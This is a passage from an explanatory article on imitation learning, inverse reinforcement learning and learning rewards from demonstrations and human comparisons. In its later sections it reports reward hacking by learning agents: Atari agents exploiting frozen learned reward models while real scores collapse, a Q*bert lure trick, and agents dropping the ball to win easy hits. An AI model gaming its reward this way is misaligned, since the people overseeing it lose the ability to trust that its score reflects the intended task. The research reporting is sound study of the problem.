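The proof uses two possible worlds that look identical in the recordings because the expert never drifts sideways in either, so the learner must guess how to respond to drift. Any smooth response that also copies the expert along the route makes drift grow in at least one world. Doing nothing would be safe in both but wouldn't copy the expert.

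In a simulation of such a task, the cloned policy got worse during training even as its error on held-out recordings fell, and every learned policy performed worse than random actions.

In both theories the learner could, in principle, represent the expert, so the difference lies elsewhere:

| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the expert | Can be exact | Only approximate |
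| Policies allowed | Any set that contains the expert's policy and is small enough to learn | Smooth, based on the current state, with no noise or the same noise everywhere |
| Effect of length, with R fixed | None | Exponential in the worst case |

The exponential result is about the worst case. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment also had continuous actions, but the agents that copied it didn't deteriorate.

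Simchowitz and colleagues also found that policies can avoid the failure in their construction if they commit to several actions at a time or if their randomness depends on the state. Plain cloning also works if the recordings spread widely enough around the expert's usual route, and the error then grows at most in proportion to H. But if disturbances grow by themselves, as when balancing a pole, no method that learns only from recordings is safe in the worst case.

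### Causal confusion

An agent can also match the expert's actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, and it will predict the recorded braking very well. When the network drives the car, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

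The lava character could fail in the same way. Suppose the state includes the previous move, and the player changes direction on one step in ten. A policy that repeats the last move matches the player's move 90% of the time without learning anything about lava, but it never turns. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

de Haan and colleagues induced the fault on purpose by adding the previous action to the input in several standard tasks. In the Atari game Pong, they displayed it as a small number on the screen. The policy that could see the number predicted held-out expert moves better than one that couldn't, and played worse. They also point to earlier results from a realistic driving game. Policies that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert better but drove about half as far and had 6.5 collisions on average,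 against 3.4 without the path. The collision figures varied a lot, but the distances, 145 and 269, point the same way.

Testing on more recordings from the same expert won't expose the problem, because the false cue works there too. One solution is to train a single network that can ignore any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets in the environment and keep the one with the highest return. On two simple control tasks, this took tens of episodes. Choosing the subset by querying the expert instead took far fewer queries than DAgger on those two tasks, but didn't work on the Atari games. The method needs inputs that separate neatly into meaningful variables, which raw camera images don't. A more recent approach, *GABRIL* (2025), uses data on where people look to steer the policy's attention away from irrelevant cues.

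### Current robots

Almost every large robot policy since 2023 has used *action chunking*, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). The policy predicts the next several actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before using a new observation. If it carries out every action in chunks of 20, a 100-step episode needs only five decisions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that people often justify long chunks by arguing that fewer decisions should mean less compounding of errors. But the robot can't react to a surprise in the middle of a chunk.

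Lazzati and colleagues tested the explanation on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They had a policy trained on chunks choose a new action at every step, using an observation several steps old. It did at least as well as normal chunking. Chunking reduced compounding error, but acting on old observations was often enough to get that benefit. Old observations also suit human data, because people's actions were easiest to predict from what was visible ten steps earlier, which fits a delay in human reactions. In some other settings, the delay didn't explain all of chunking's benefit, and the researchers attribute the rest to chunking working like a combination of several policies with different delays.

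The recordings can also be improved. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed adding noise to some of the expert's runs so that the data includes corrections a flawless run would never contain. This gives some of the benefit of DAgger without having the expert return to label the copy's mistakes. They also proved that long enough chunks of actions keep a copy stable if disturbances die out when the robot acts without feedback.

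### How far more data helps

Fifty demonstrations per task is not many, but a policy for many tasks needs far more. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than 8,300 hours of human play. The model plays several 3D games at a level competitive with people. According to the *NitroGen* project page, the cost of paying players for recordings had limited earlier projects to a few games. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) avoided that cost by using public videos that show the player's controller inputs on screen. Software extracted the actions from these videos, producing a dataset of 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games.

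Researchers disagree about whether scale eliminates causal confusion. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* reports that larger models and more data reduce it significantly. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case where copying an input solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data removes the shortcut.

These findings are compatible. Repeating the last move fails on the 10% of steps where the player turns, so a policy can lower its loss by learning about the lava, and more data makes that easier. But if an arrow on the screen lit up at every turn, following the arrow would always be right. A policy that did so could not lower its loss further by learning about the lava, even with more recordings of the same kind.

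Large robot policies still have this weakness outside the recorded conditions. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites findings that general-purpose policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and that rewording the instruction has little effect. One proposed explanation is that the images overwhelm the instruction's few words. Researchers have found separate fixes for several such failures, but no fix has been shown to work on a different failure. DAgger is more general but still requires a lot of expert labeling.

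*Physical AI* recommends checking what the data covers, among other things, before blaming supervised learning. If the character walks into lava, the designer should first check whether the recordings show a player turning away from it. If they don't, the designer can record such situations, ask the expert to label the copy's mistakes, or continue training with a reward.

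## Can the objective behind a demonstration be recovered?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reasons for a player's recorded behaviour by searching for a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) proposed three algorithms for this problem and suggested using them to teach an agent a skill or to find out what a natural system is optimizing.

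A reward function takes more work to use than a copied policy, because an agent still has to train on it, but it has an advantage when the environment changes. If the designer moves the lava onto the player's old route, a cloned character may walk into it, whereas an agent with the player's reward function can look for another route. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a learned reward remains a useful starting point for an agent whose world differs mildly from the demonstrator's, for example by having extra states.

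### Why one detour fits many rewards

Take the map from the first worked example, where the short route takes four steps and touches lava on the second, and the detour takes six. Suppose the detour also runs along five squares of paved path before the target. The player always takes the detour. With γ at 0.9, here are three reward functions that fit:

| Reward function | Return of short route | Return of detour |
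|---|---|---|
| +10 for the target, −2 for lava | 5.49 | 5.90 |
| +10 for the target, +0.5 for each path square | 7.29 | 7.95 |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 |

The first player avoids lava, the second likes the path, and the third has no preferences and happens to take it. If somebody drains the lava, the first player should switch to the short route and the second should keep to the path. So the explanations all fit the recordings but predict different behavior on the new map, where the designer wanted the reward to help.

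Even if the designer knows that the player is avoiding lava, the recordings don't determine the size of the penalty. With a reward of +10 for reaching the target, the detour is best for any penalty above about 1.54, so the recordings fit penalties of 2 and 1,000 equally well.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives Ng and Russell's test for whether a reward fits. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the player chooses action a₁ in state s. The reward fits if, for every state s and every other action a,

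Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P is the probability of landing in s′, and V is the player's expected return from there. The player's action must lead to an expected return at least as high as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this inequality because both sides are zero.

Ng and Russell responded by choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the player's policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb. In the lava example, the gap between the two routes grows with the penalty, so if the target's reward is fixed, the rule picks the largest penalty allowed, regardless of how much the player dislikes lava.

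### Matching features instead of finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng found a way to live with the ambiguity. They describe each state by a list of *features*, such as whether the character is in lava, and assume that the player's reward is a weighted sum of them. The return of a policy is then

w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …

where μ₁ is the expected discounted total of the first feature and w₁ is its weight. The designer can estimate the totals from the recordings but doesn't know the weights. However, if the agent's totals equal the player's, their returns are equal too, whatever the weights are. If the totals differ by a distance of at most ε, the returns differ by at most ε for any weights whose sizes add up to no more than 1.

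Their algorithm builds up a set of policies:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the player beats every policy in the set by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, add it to the set and go back to step 2.

On the lava map, let the features be standing in lava and reaching the target. The player's totals are 0 for lava and 0.59 for the target. If the first policy takes the short route, its totals are 0.9 and 0.73. The algorithm then goes as follows:

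| Round | Weight on lava | Weight on target | Best policy for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.99 | −0.15 | Stand still |
| 2 | −0.63 | 0.78 | Take the detour |

In the first round, the player seems to dislike the target, because the short route reaches it sooner than the player's detour does. Comparing the player with a character that stands still corrects this, and the second round reproduces the detour exactly. But the final weights amount to a lava penalty of 8.1 for every 10 points at the target. If the player's true penalty was 2, the algorithm has found the right policy but a lava penalty about four times too large.

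Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee covers performance, not the reward. They tested the algorithm on a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm imitated every style, though a person chose the final policy by inspection. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The learned weights for that style included a tiny bonus for collisions, which the driver had not intended.

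The method also needs few demonstrations if the features are good. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with 64 features marking larger regions, it approached the expert's performance after a handful of recorded trajectories, far fewer than methods that copied actions needed. A designer who leaves out an important feature loses that advantage, because an agent can't match, for example, the player's care for energy if energy isn't one of the features.

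### Maximum entropy

Real players don't always take the best route. If a player takes the detour eight times out of ten, neither route alone matches the recordings, and on a larger map many different mixtures of routes could. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the mixture that matches the feature totals while otherwise spreading probability as evenly as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory τ is

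P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the undiscounted sum of rewards along the trajectory, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

With two routes, the arithmetic is short. Suppose each step costs 0.5 and a step in lava costs a further c, while both routes earn the same at the target. The short route then earns −2 − c and the detour −3, leaving out the target. If c is 1, the two are equal and the model predicts 50% for each. It therefore expects 0.5 lava steps per episode, but the player averages 0.2, so the algorithm raises c. It stops at about 2.39, where

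P(detour) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴·³⁹) ≈ 0.80

and the model's lava count matches the player's. The difference between the model's feature counts and the player's also gives the direction of each update on larger problems.

This model finally gives a reason to reject the all-zero reward, which predicts an even split between the two routes and so makes the ten recordings about seven times less likely than the fitted model does. But the fit determines only the difference in reward between the routes, about 1.39. If steps carry no penalty, c is 1.39 instead of 2.39, and the fit is just as good. If the player takes the detour in all ten recordings, a larger c always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit unless the designer constrains it.

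Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS recordings covered more than 100,000 miles. The model described roads by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns, and assumed the same weights on these counts for every trip. On 7,403 trips kept back for testing, its most likely route shared 78.8% of the distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival model. Much of the gain over the fastest route therefore came from learning drivers' preferences, and a smaller part from using this method to learn them. The test measured how well the weights predict routes in the same city, which is easier than showing that they capture the drivers' reasons.

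### Imitation with a discriminator

The methods so far need somebody to choose the features, and many inverse methods also need to train an agent from scratch every time they adjust the weights. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) avoids both requirements. It proves that if the reward is unrestricted, inferring it and then training on it gives a policy that takes each action in each state as often as the expert does. The algorithm can therefore aim for that match directly.

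GAIL trains two neural networks. One is the policy. The other is a *discriminator*, which takes in a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert. In each round, the agent plays, the discriminator trains to tell its steps from the expert's, and the policy trains by reinforcement learning with

−log(1 − D)

as its reward. A step that looks like the expert's, with D at 0.9, earns 2.3, and a step with D at 0.1 earns 0.11. As the agent improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences, until it can do no better than guess.

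Because the agent acts in the environment, it encounters the states its own mistakes lead to and learns to recover from them. This addresses compounding error without further input from the expert. On nine control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, controlling a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on one simple task, reaching for a point with an arm.

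GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but Ho and Ermon found that it still took about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from the true reward. That much interaction is practical in a simulator but can be impossible on a robot that breaks when it falls.

It also doesn't give the designer a usable reward, because when the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere and every step earns the same 0.69. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tried to recover a reward that would still work after the environment changed.

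### Separating the reward from shaping

Their method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a particular form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π is the agent's current policy and f is a function that the discriminator learns. Suppose that at a junction the expert goes north 80% of the time and the agent 50%. If the discriminator receives equally many visits from each, a move north came from the expert with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. The discriminator outputs this probability when exp(f) is 0.8. In general, once the agent matches the expert, f is the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action.

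This f is a valid reward but of little use on a new map. It rewards going north at the junction because the expert went north there. If the designer blocks the northern route, it still rewards trying to go north. The function mixes the expert's preferences with the layout of the old map.

Fu and colleagues trace the mixing to potential-based shaping. Because shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, recordings from one map can't show whether a reward includes it. Suppose the learned reward adds a bonus for the action "north" because north led closer to the target in the original map. If north leads into a wall in another map, the bonus is no longer shaping and can change which policy is best.

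AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The second part has exactly the form of a shaping term, so h can absorb the advantage of being closer to the target and leave g with only the reward. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes, and the map connects states in a suitable way. They also proved that, conversely, a reward must depend only on the state if it gives the right policy under every possible change to the environment's dynamics.

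In one test, a simulated point had to pass to the left of a wall during training and to the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. With the other learned rewards, and with the policy copied from GAIL, the point followed the old route into the wall. In a second test, a four-legged robot learned to run, then had two of its legs disabled and shrunk. The policy from GAIL didn't move forward and scored −59. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl with the hind legs and scored 130. Training on the true reward gave 316, so the recovered reward transferred, but far from perfectly.

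The state-only restriction hurts performance when the true reward depends on actions. On a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,840 without the restriction and 892 with it. A game designer can express a preference for avoiding lava in terms of states alone, but a preference against jumping may need actions as well.

### Removing the reinforcement learning step

GAIL and AIRL both alternate between training a discriminator and improving the policy by reinforcement learning, and each step can destabilize the other. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (ASAF; Barde, Roy and colleagues, 2020), which is also a chapter of Roy's thesis, removes the reinforcement learning step.

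Since AIRL's exp(f) ends up equal to the expert's policy anyway, ASAF makes it a policy from the start. Its discriminator contains two policies: the agent's current policy π, which stays fixed during the update, and a new policy π̃, which the discriminator learns. For whole trajectories,

D(τ) = π̃(τ) / (π̃(τ) + π(τ))

where π(τ) is the product of the probabilities that π gives to the actions in the trajectory. The probabilities of the environment's own responses are the same for both policies and cancel.

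At the junction above, the discriminator should output 0.62 for a move north. Since π gives north a probability of 0.5, the discriminator can output this only if π̃ gives north a probability of 0.8. Training the discriminator is a classification problem, and solving it also produces the expert's policy, so the algorithm copies π̃ into the agent instead of updating the agent with reinforcement learning. It then collects new trajectories and repeats, because one round isn't enough with limited data and imperfect training.

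The experiments covered simple control problems, simulated walking robots and Pommerman, a game in which agents place bombs in a maze. ASAF was competitive with established imitation methods on these tasks, and dropping the reinforcement learning step roughly halved the work of implementing and running the algorithm. But ASAF learns how the expert acts, so a designer who wants a reward that still works when the map is redesigned needs something like AIRL's separation.

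### What perfect recordings would reveal

More recordings reduce errors from chance, but they can't tell apart rewards that predict the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly what remains unknown when the learner knows the player's policy perfectly and the player follows the maximum-entropy model. Every reward that fits has the form

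R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

and V can be any function of the state. Choosing V = 0, for instance, gives a reward for doing whatever the player would do.

On a map with 100 squares and four moves, a reward consists of 400 numbers, one for each move on each square. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities on each square must add up to 1. The other 100 are the values of V, and no number of recordings from that map will reveal them. AIRL avoids this problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the square, which leaves 100 unknown rewards instead of 400.

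Another solution is to watch the player in a second environment. Cao and colleagues proved that if the reward stays the same, watching the player in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. The second environment might have the same squares but an icy floor, so that moves lead to different places. A reward for going north, which explained the player's choices when north led to the target, would then no longer explain them.

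Multiple maps help in the simpler lava example too. A six-step detour showed that the penalty was above 1.54. If the player crosses the lava on another map, where the detour takes eight steps and is worth only 4.78, the penalty must be below 2.79. A few more maps could narrow the range further if the player cares about the same things on all of them and always takes the best route.

### When the demonstrator isn't rational

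The second proviso is harder to satisfy. Every method here assumes some rule by which the player turns preferences into actions, such as taking the best route or taking better routes exponentially more often. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what happens if that rule is unknown as well, in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy. The detour then has explanations like these:

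| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the highest return | Target +10, lava −2 |
| Chooses the lowest return | Target −10, lava +2 |
| Follows a fixed rule and ignores the reward | 0 everywhere |

The second player likes lava, hates the target and always chooses the actions that serve those preferences worst. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves every action the same, so the first two explanations predict the same behavior on every possible map. Watching the player in more environments, which resolved the ambiguity Cao and colleagues studied, therefore cannot show which explanation is correct. The difference matters because an agent that competently maximizes the second reward will stand in the lava.

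Choosing the simplest explanation of a demonstration doesn't reliably identify the person's objective. Behaviour that fits a person choosing the actions with the highest reward also fits a person choosing the lowest, if the sign of every reward is reversed, and the second description is hardly longer. Real human planning, with its habits and lapses of attention, is complicated, so a false explanation may even be simpler than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what people want or how they fail, and can't learn all of them from behaviour.

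It is implausible that the player loves lava and always fails to reach it, but the recordings alone don't rule this out. People reject the explanation using background knowledge, which they rely on all the time. Less extreme cases are harder, because a step into lava could be a slip, an experiment or a deliberate shortcut, and common sense doesn't settle which.

Small mistakes about the planner can also cause large errors. Suppose the player discounts at 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.9. For the player, the detour is best whenever the lava penalty is above 0.20, but a learner that sees the detour will conclude that the penalty is above 1.54. If the penalty was 0.5, the learner's estimate is more than three times the true value, and an agent trained on it will take detours that the player would consider absurd.

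Skalse and Abate studied such errors in general in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and found that standard models of the demonstrator aren't robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about how the environment works. Some errors are harmless. If the player is twice as sensitive to reward as the maximum-entropy model assumes, the inferred rewards are all twice as large and the best policy stays the same. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) showed that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

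One response is to build known biases into the planner. If the designer has reason to think that players look only five steps ahead, the learner can search for rewards that would lead a player with that limit to act as recorded. The designer could also measure the bias on a map where the player's goal is known, for instance because the player is paid to reach the target quickly, and then use the resulting planner on other maps. Both approaches add the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann argue is necessary, and they work only to the extent that the assumption holds on the maps where the goal is unknown.

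### Asking the demonstrator

A more common failure is that the demonstrator cares about something but doesn't pay attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the laptop doesn't matter or the person had too much to think about.

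They add an attention level β for each feature to the maximum-entropy model:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

where φ₁ is the total of the first feature along the trajectory and w₁ its weight. The demonstrations depend only on the product βw. A weight of 2 with an attention of 0.5 predicts the same behaviour as a weight of 1 with full attention, and if attention is zero, any weight fits.

Their system looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. It compares the variation with simulations in which an agent did or didn't account for each feature, and uses a language model to judge which features are likely to matter for the task. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation and in a study with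 people and a real robot arm, the system recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or more data alone.

However, the person may have neglected the laptop because handling it well was difficult, and asking for another demonstration doesn't make it easier. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better. It keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks mostly about the neglected features and tells the person to focus on them. In simulation, starting from these estimates beat standard preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, starting this way and telling people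 what to focus on each improved the recovered reward, and the two worked better together.

The simulated people in those experiments chose according to the same kind of model that the robot assumed, so the study with real people is more important evidence. Answers to questions also need interpretation, since someone could deliberately pick the trajectory they like less. But it's safer to assume that people usually pick the trajectory they prefer than that they meant everything they did while carrying a full cup.

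Asking questions still can't uncover a feature that nobody listed. Both systems start from a set of candidate features, and the later one pushes a feature's weight towards zero if the language model labels it irrelevant. If a game's designers list lava, energy and distance but forget noise, the character won't ask whether it should avoid waking the guards.

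## Can demonstrations and rewards together produce agents better than their teachers?

Suppose the target is six steps away, but the player habitually takes eight. With +10 for reaching the target and γ at 0.9, the player's return is 4.78, while the best route earns 5.90. A cloned character can't learn the shorter route, because its loss measures agreement with the player and goes up when it takes that route. Imitation with a discriminator has the same limit, since it rewards steps that look like the player's.

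The limit isn't exact. If the player makes the right move on nine out of ten visits to every square and a random mistake on the tenth, a copy that always picks the player's most common move will always be right. This removes random mistakes but not habitual ones, and in practice copies usually do worse than their teachers. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) trained copies of a human player on 42 Atari games in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, and the copies scored below the player in every game.

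From a reward for reaching the target, the agent can learn that six steps are better than eight. Demonstrations help with the main weakness of a sparse reward, which is that random exploration rarely finds it. Random moves would find a single correct sequence of twenty about once in a trillion attempts, but a cloned character that gets each move right 80% of the time finds it about once in 87, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to take over.

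Designers can first train an agent to imitate the demonstrations and then train it on a reward, or they can keep using the demonstrations throughout training. If they have no reward, they can rank the demonstrations from worst to best and use the ranking to learn a reward that extends beyond the best demonstration.

### From cloning to reward

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, started by cloning 30 million expert moves and then improved by playing against itself, according to Hester and colleagues.

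Switching from cloning to reward can also damage the policy. Many agents keep the policy and the value function in separate networks, and cloning trains only the policy. When reinforcement learning begins, the untrained value network's poor estimates make the policy worse. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, found that this destroyed a cloned block-stacking policy almost immediately, and the agent ended up no better than one that had only been cloned.

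Hester and colleagues' algorithm, DQfD, avoids this by training the value estimates on the demonstrations too. The agent estimates Q(s, a), the return it expects after taking action a in state s, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Demonstrations alone aren't enough to determine these estimates, because they never show what happens after the actions the demonstrator avoided. The network might assign far too high a value to stepping into lava, and training would then spread that error to the states leading up to it.

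DQfD therefore adds a loss for each recorded state:

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, player's action)

The margin m(a) is 0 for the player's action and 0.8 for every other action. If the player went north, and the network values north at 5.0 and east at 5.5, the loss is (5.5 + 0.8) − 5.0 = 1.3. The loss is zero only when the network values north at least 0.8 higher than every other move. Two other losses make each estimate consistent with the rewards that followed and with the estimates one and ten steps later, and a fourth discourages large network weights.

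After this pretraining, the DQfD agent starts to play and also learns from its own experience. It never deletes the demonstrations from its data, and it continues to apply the margin loss to them.

The human player supplied 3 to 12 episodes per game. On 41 of the 42 games, DQfD did better over its first million steps than a similar algorithm without demonstrations. That algorithm needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the player's best episode in 14 games. It was the first such agent to get a positive score on Pitfall, where rewards are rare and penalties common.

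A reward can help an agent outperform its teacher, but in two thirds of the games it didn't. Some of these games are hard. The margin loss may also be part of the reason, because it keeps pushing the value of the demonstrator's action above those of the alternatives even when the agent has found a better action. Nair and colleagues argue that this can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator.

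### Dropping the demonstrations where they are worse

Nair and colleagues also kept a cloning loss during reinforcement learning, but switched it off wherever the agent had found a better action:

L = Σ ‖π(s) − a‖² × [Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s))]

Here a is the demonstrator's action and π(s) is the policy's. The bracket equals 1 if the value network rates the demonstrator's action higher and 0 otherwise. If the player takes an unnecessary detour around a corner, the character copies it until the value network rates the shortcut higher. The loss then stops applying at that corner, but it still applies near the lava, where the player's moves are better.

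They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to build a tower of blocks. The reward was 1 when every block was in place and 0 otherwise. A person recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality, including some in which blocks fell. The success rates were:

| Method | Two blocks | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning only | 65% | 1% |
| Cloning, then reward | 65% | 1% |
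| Reward with the filtered cloning loss | 99% | 99% |

The agent almost never grasped a block by moving at random, so it learned nothing from the reward alone. Cloning was often good enough for one careful placement but not for two in a row. Combining the two worked on tasks where each failed alone.

The agent needed more help to build taller towers. With four blocks, its success rate rose from 1% to 54% when some training episodes started partway through a demonstration. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot somebody would have to rebuild the half-finished tower each time. With six blocks, the agent also needed a reward for each correctly placed block, and it still succeeded only 32% of the time, a result from a single training run.

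The reward for each stacked block created a problem. Without the cloning loss, the agent stacked one more block and then stopped, because another attempt might knock over the blocks that were already earning reward. With the cloning loss, it kept building. In this case, the demonstrations helped the agent find the reward and also corrected a fault in it.

*Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019), a direct follow-up, solved a similar set of stacking tasks without demonstrations.

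### Learning from a ranking

Both methods need a reward function from the designer. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) avoided this requirement in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They pointed out that inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so a bad demonstrator leads to a bad agent. Their algorithm, T-REX, instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

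Suppose a clumsy player crosses the map three times and spends ten, six and two steps in lava. Nobody has shown the agent a clean crossing, but someone ranks the three from worst to best. T-REX trains a neural network to give each state a reward, so that better trajectories have higher totals. It models the probability that trajectory B ranks above trajectory A as

exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

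where R is the sum of the predicted rewards. If each lava step costs 0.5, the crossing with six lava steps beats the one with ten with a probability of 0.88. A reward of zero everywhere would give 0.5, so the ranking rules out the empty explanation that caused trouble for inverse reinforcement learning. An agent that trains on the learned reward can then avoid lava entirely and do better than any of the demonstrations.

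This works only if the pattern continues beyond the examples. If the better crossings also took longer, the network might learn to reward slowness. Something similar happened in Pong, where the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game. It outscored the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

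These results were obtained under favourable conditions. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents, many of them poor players, so they were easy to beat. The rankings were based on the true game score, and the results are for the best of three training runs. When crowd workers ranked pairs of demonstrations instead, they agreed with the true ranking on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With their rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. With demonstrations from human novices and correct rankings, it beat the best human in three of five games.

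A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward was right, either. In Q*bert, T-REX scored 32,346, about 40 times the best demonstration's score, although its learned reward poorly predicted the scores of play better than the demonstrations. The agent had found that it could score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick absent from the demonstrations. This trick happened to earn points in the real game, but an unexpected trick could just as easily have earned only predicted reward.

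### Adding human comparisons

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, updated the learned reward as the agent improved. The agent began with DQfD's pretraining, then played without access to the game score. An annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, and a reward model learned from these comparisons using the same kind of formula as T-REX. The agent trained on the predicted reward, and its play provided new clips to compare.

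About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. With more comparisons, the agents surpassed human play in Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations were essential in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent has to explore for a long time before it scores. Comparisons alone led to no progress there because every clip showed equally useless play. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed for a given level of performance.

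The researchers then tested whether the reward models worked without further updates. They froze the models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model, and their predicted reward kept rising while their game score collapsed.

An agent that only copies its teacher can't fail in this way, because it has no reward to exploit. An agent that can earn more reward than its teacher can also earn it in ways the teacher would never have chosen. Hester and colleagues mention that in Road Runner, where the reward is the ordinary game score, agents typically find a scoring exploit that looks nothing like human play.

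Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent hacking only with frozen reward models. When comparisons continued during training, the exploits appeared in the clips and the annotator could mark them as bad, though scores still dipped temporarily in some runs. This is good evidence for keeping an annotator involved, but in most of the experiments the annotator was a program that consulted the true game score, so it could recognise any exploit that lowered the score within a clip.

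Real people did about as well in most games but clearly worse in three. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. People also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising, but this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. The demonstrations guided exploration better.

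### Robots that improve with practice

For a robot, a reward as simple as "the part is in the slot" is often easy to state but almost impossible to find by chance. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined such a reward with demonstrations and live corrections in a system called HIL-SERL:

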